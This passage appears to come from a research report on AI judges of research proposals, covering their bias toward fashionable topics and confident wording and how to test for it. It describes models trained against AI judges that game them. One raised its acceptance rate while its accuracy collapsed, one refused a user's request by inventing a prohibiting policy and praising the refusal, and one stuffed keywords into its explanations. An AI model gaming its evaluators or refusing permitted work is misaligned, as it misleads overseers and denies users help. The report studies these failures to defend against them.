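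People also find close pairs difficult. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students judged each pair of proposals. They were unanimous on only 7–12% of pairs that compared a trained model's proposal with one derived from human work, and on 27–32% when the other proposal came from a model that had only been prompted. Li and Chen point out that experts agreed on 56% of rankings of research ideas in one study, compared with 66% and 72% for complete papers at two conferences.

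Closeness cannot fully explain the results, because other researchers agreed with 77% of the labels in TASTE. The models did much worse when both proposals answered the same question, apparently because they rewarded the proposal that followed the question more closely. LMCA has no equivalent feature that could mislead a judge. Scientific Judge predicts citations, so its high accuracy doesn't conflict with either result.

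A judge can rate novelty generously when asked about it and still give it little weight in an overall verdict. This would also explain why Jiang's judge gave high novelty ratings to ideas that nobody followed up, while the models in TASTE mostly ignored novelty when choosing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals with a similar pattern. Human reviewers were more likely to select the proposals that people rated as novel, but GPT-4o was not.

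### Confident framing and complex words

Kousha and Thelwall found that ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles with more complex abstracts, but the complexity could have come from the topic. A later experiment with edited papers suggests that complex wording alone has little effect. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite 120 conference submissions, strengthening or weakening one of six features at a time. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

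| Feature | Change when strengthened | Change when weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Claims to be new | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complex vocabulary and sentences | +0.02 | +0.01 |

*Average change in overall score, on a scale that runs to 10, from* Li, Wang and colleagues.

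Complex vocabulary made almost no difference, so the pattern in the journal articles may come more from topic than from long words. The comparison is loose because Kousha and Thelwall studied an older model that read abstracts from other fields. Emphasizing evidence and claiming to be new had much larger effects. Papers with the stronger emphasis on evidence were 13 percentage points more likely to score 6 or above than those with the weaker emphasis.

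These edits changed more than wording, since the rewriting models could reorganise the text and present results differently as long as they kept the findings the same. Part of the higher score could be fair, because a paper that points out its most informative comparison may be easier for a reviewer to understand.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, made narrower edits to 504 papers. One version of each paper stated its claims confidently and another hedged them, for example by replacing "preserving" with "seeking to preserve". All six AI reviewers favoured the confident version more often than the hedged one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version the higher score for 40% of papers and the hedged version the higher score for 6%. It scored 21% of papers above the acceptance threshold only in the confident version, and 3% only in the hedged version.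 Switching between styles typical of native and non-native English writers had little effect.

Much of the difference came from reviewers penalising hedging. All six reviewers scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions clearly above them. The hedged papers had about nine times as many hedges as the originals, and some of those hedges could suggest real doubt about the result. Even so, a judge with this preference would tend to favour an overconfident research agent over a careful one.

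Neither study tested fashionable terms such as "scalable oversight". Their results suggest that the framing of the fashionable sycophancy proposal might affect a judge more than its elaborate vocabulary.

### A model of merit and fashion

A judge can have respectable accuracy even if fashion counts as much as merit. To see how, let Q be a work's merit and F its fashionability, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume that the two are independent and that the judge's score is

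> S = 0.6Q + 0.6F + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.28, which brings the total variance to 1 (0.36 + 0.36 + 0.28). The score's correlation with merit is therefore 0.6. If everything is normally distributed, the judge picks the better of two random works with probability ½ + arcsin(0.6)/π, or about 70%. Two human committees at NeurIPS would also agree on the order of a random pair of papers about 70% of the time.

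Suppose the judge picks the highest-scoring of 100 works. That score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen work is about 1.5 standard deviations above average in merit (0.6 × 2.5) and equally far above average in fashionability. This is much better than choosing at random. A judge with the same noise but no preference for fashion would have a correlation of 0.75 with merit and choose a work about 1.9 standard deviations above average in merit. The biased judge therefore achieves about a fifth less gain in merit than the unbiased one.

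Training a research model on the scores can be much worse. Suppose the model can raise merit by q and fashionability by f, at a cost that grows with the square of each:

> net reward = 0.6q + 0.6f − ½aq² − ½bf²

The net reward is highest at q = 0.6/a and f = 0.6/b. If merit is ten times as costly as fashion, with a = 2 and b = 0.2, merit rises by 0.3 standard deviations and fashionability by 3. The score rises by nearly 2, and fashion accounts for 91% of the increase. More generally,

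> f ÷ q = (weight on fashion ÷ weight on merit) × (a ÷ b)

Halving the judge's weight on fashion would still leave fashionability rising five times as much as merit. The two would rise equally only if the weight on fashion were a tenth of the weight on merit. A judge could therefore be good enough for filtering proposals but not for training.

Merit still improves a little in this version, because effort spent on fashion doesn't reduce it. If the model's total effort is fixed, only one-eleventh of it goes to merit, and merit rises about 30% as much as it would under a judge that ignored fashion. Liu, Wang and colleagues trace this general problem to 1991 work by Holmström and Milgrom, which showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can draw effort away from what is not.

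The factor of ten is only an example, but merit is probably harder to achieve than fashion, since the AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* matched human work more closely in presentation than in expected success. Merit and fashion may also be related in practice, since good work can make a topic popular. If so, a judge used as a filter would select some merit by choosing fashionable work. That benefit could disappear in training if the model learned to copy the fashion without the merit.

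### Training against an AI judge

In experiments on other tasks, scores have risen without the work improving. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems. The reward came from an AI judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, yet acceptance rates rose in all 11 combinations where they were recorded. In the worst one, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. In another, a strong judge accepted a clearly written solution that was correct until the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

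Wang also trained the models with the correct answers as the reward. This improved the larger model's accuracy by 5 points, so the judges were the reason it failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller model didn't clearly improve with either reward. Larger judges from the same family accepted fewer wrong answers. By the later stages of training, the largest judge accepted about half of all wrong answers and the smallest accepted nearly all of them.

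Most research proposals, unlike most mathematics problems, have no answer to check against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied open-ended requests, using one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then trained other models to score well with those judges. On a fixed test, the best judge that scored without reasoning reached an agreement of 0.90 with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect. Yet every model trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got high scores from that judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed this, and detailed rubrics did not prevent it.

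Judges that reasoned before scoring only seemed to solve the problem. The models trained against them also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but one had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a policy that prohibited it, and add a note praising the refusal. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried several changes to gpt-oss-120b's prompt, and it still failed to detect this behavior. The trained model also beat a standard competitor in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge. A second AI judge is therefore a weak check on a model trained against the first. The same objection applies to Scientific Thinker's win rates.

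*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a failure that directly involves vocabulary. An AI judge scored an agent's explanations for its answers, and an automatic optimiser revised the agent's instructions to raise the scores. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser made the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. This raised the scores without improving the explanations.

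Weaker optimisation does less damage. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Li, Wang and colleagues prompted models, without training them, to revise papers by strengthening all six features at once. Scores rose by an average of 0.38 when Claude Opus 4.8 revised the papers but by only 0.03 when GPT-5.5 did, and the gains diminished after a second round. So a laboratory that lets agents revise their proposals twice has less to worry about than one that trains them on the scores.

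The LMCA team sees training against its own judge as a natural next step, though in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* it expects reward hacking to be a major challenge.

### Testing vocabulary, framing and soundness together

A laboratory could measure how fashion and soundness each affect a judge's scores by making four versions of each proposal: plain and sound, fashionable and sound, plain and flawed, and fashionable and flawed. For the sycophancy proposal, the flawed versions would leave out the control for over-correction. If leaving out that control lowered the score by 0.2 points and fashionable writing raised it by 0.3, the judge would score the flawed, fashionable version above the sound, plain one.

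A test should change vocabulary and framing in separate rewrites, and experts should check them. Comparing two rewritten versions is better than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting alone can change a score. In the study by Li, Wang and colleagues, making a paper's contributions less prominent raised its score slightly.

The test also needs a judge with a known bias, to show that it can detect bias. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three AI reviewers to give substantial weight to style. GPT-5.5 then favoured the native-style versions 6.8 times as often as the non-native ones, compared with 1.3 times under the normal prompt. Without a check like this, a finding of no bias could mean the rewrites were too similar.

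The planted flaws should vary in difficulty. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the flaws, and some of the flaws in the harder set were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. By contrast, Zubeldia and colleagues' strongest systems caught 57–73% of even the subtlest planted errors.

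The number of proposals depends on how much the difference in score between two versions varies:

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ shift to detect)²

If the score differences between two versions of each proposal have a standard deviation of 0.5, a test needs about 200 proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of 0.1 points at the 5% significance level. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for four of their six models. The difference between two single reviews would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so testing those models would take nearly 400 proposals, or 200 with two reviews of each version. Testing Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose repeated reviews had a standard deviation of 1.24, would take about 2,400 proposals with single reviews.

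### Testing topic

Testing whether a judge favors popular topics requires comparing proposals of similar merit. Researchers could collect proposals on popular and neglected topics, have experts rate their merit, and pair each proposal on a popular topic with an equally rated one on a neglected topic. A judge with no preference for popular topics should choose the popular one in about half of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the number in TASTE, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so a judge that chose the popular topic 57% of the time could easily seem unbiased. About 1,000 pairs would reduce the margin to 3 points. Both margins assume that the pairs are independent, so using the same proposal in many pairs would make the result less certain.

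Errors in the experts' ratings can make a fair judge look biased towards popular topics. Suppose proposals on popular topics really are better by half a standard deviation on average, and the ratings are as reliable as a NeurIPS committee's scores, where independent sets have a correlation of 0.586. When two proposals have the same rating, the one on the popular topic will still be better by about 0.2 standard deviations on average ((1 − 0.586) × 0.5), because its rating is more likely to be too low. Averaging four independent sets of ratings would reduce this gap to less than 0.1.

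More ratings wouldn't help if all the experts preferred popular topics. Some of the experts should work on neglected topics, and experimental results would be a better label than ratings where they exist. The proposals also need competent authors. In *IdeaTaste*, AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper got the worst reviews, which suggests that they were weaker and not just overlooked. If a test used such proposals to represent neglected topics, low scores from a judge could reflect either the unpopular topic or the poor quality of the proposals.

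*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes showing a judge the same pair several times, with correct, misleading or no information about the period or group whose taste applies. For alignment research, evaluators could tell the judge that a topic had recently become popular or gone out of favour. This test would be inexpensive, but it would measure only how the judge responds to explicit claims about fashion. A judge could ignore those claims and still prefer topics that were common in its training data.

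### Repeating the tests after training

A judge that passes these tests may still fail once a model starts training against it, because the model will produce text unlike anything in the original test. The laboratory should therefore train a small research model on the judge's scores and repeat the tests at several stages. Experts who haven't seen the scores should also assess a sample of the model's new proposals. If the judge's scores keep rising while the experts' ratings level off, training should stop.

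Optimising a prompt could reveal some weaknesses with less effort. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a model's reward by changing its instructions instead of its weights. The resulting prompts described in plain language how the model exploited the reward, and deleting those descriptions improved its behaviour while keeping the legitimate gains. If a prompt optimised against a judge of alignment proposals included advice to mention recursive self-improvement, the laboratory would know what to fix.

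The laboratory should also set aside some proposals that it does not use to improve the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels on 80% of the 15 cases its developers used to adjust it, but on only 52% of the full set of 54.

### Possible remedies

A laboratory could have a model rewrite every proposal in the same plain style before the judge reads it. *ECHO* (2026) tested something similar on peer reviews, using an attack that links anonymous reviews to submissions by their style and content. Rewriting the reviews in neutral academic English removed about 60% of the information in their style but almost none in their content. The attack still put the right submission among its top ten candidates half the time, compared with 5% by chance. Plain rewriting should therefore weaken a bias towards fashionable vocabulary, but a popular topic would remain just as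 recognisable. Rewriting could also remove an important hedge.

Telling the judge to ignore presentation is simpler but less reliable. Li, Wang and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that asked for concrete evidence and told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the score gap between papers that emphasized their evidence strongly and those that did so weakly grew from 0.46 to 0.72. Yin and colleagues' warning to their judges worked better, perhaps because it named specific cues, such as invented authorities, and the questions had right answers.

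Asking for a separate soundness score doesn't isolate soundness either. In the same edit tests, changing the emphasis on evidence or the claims of novelty affected the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score. It would be safer to give the judge specific checks, such as whether the proposal has a control for over-correction, and reject proposals that fail them. People could then choose among the rest by importance. This would stop a fashionable topic from making up for a missing control, but people could still favour popular topics when they judge importance.

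Panels of judges reduce noise, but not a bias that all the judges share. In the model of merit and fashion, averaging the scores of an unlimited number of judges would raise pairwise accuracy only from 70% to 75%, because they would all still give fashion the same weight as merit. A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes, as Litvak's systems did, whereas running the same model three times found nothing extra. But the best system made 512 comments to find 71 errors, and somebody would have to sort through them all. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right.

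For finished research, the judge could also see records of how the agents did the work. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an audit of automated research systems in which the auditor detected problems such as data leakage with 54% accuracy from the paper alone and 82% with the workflow records. Proposals have no workflow records, so a laboratory could instead run a few randomly chosen proposals that the judge rejected, to see whether the judge was discarding good work on neglected topics.

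Partial fixes may not change what authors do. Liu, Wang and colleagues model a community in which authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful assessment and superficial signals. An author's advantage from designing work to get accepted is α + βy, where y is the share of reviews that are superficial. With α = −0.2 and β = 0.5, for example, authors benefit from doing this whenever more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Reducing that share from 90% to 50% would improve many individual decisions, but authors would still do better by designing work to get accepted.
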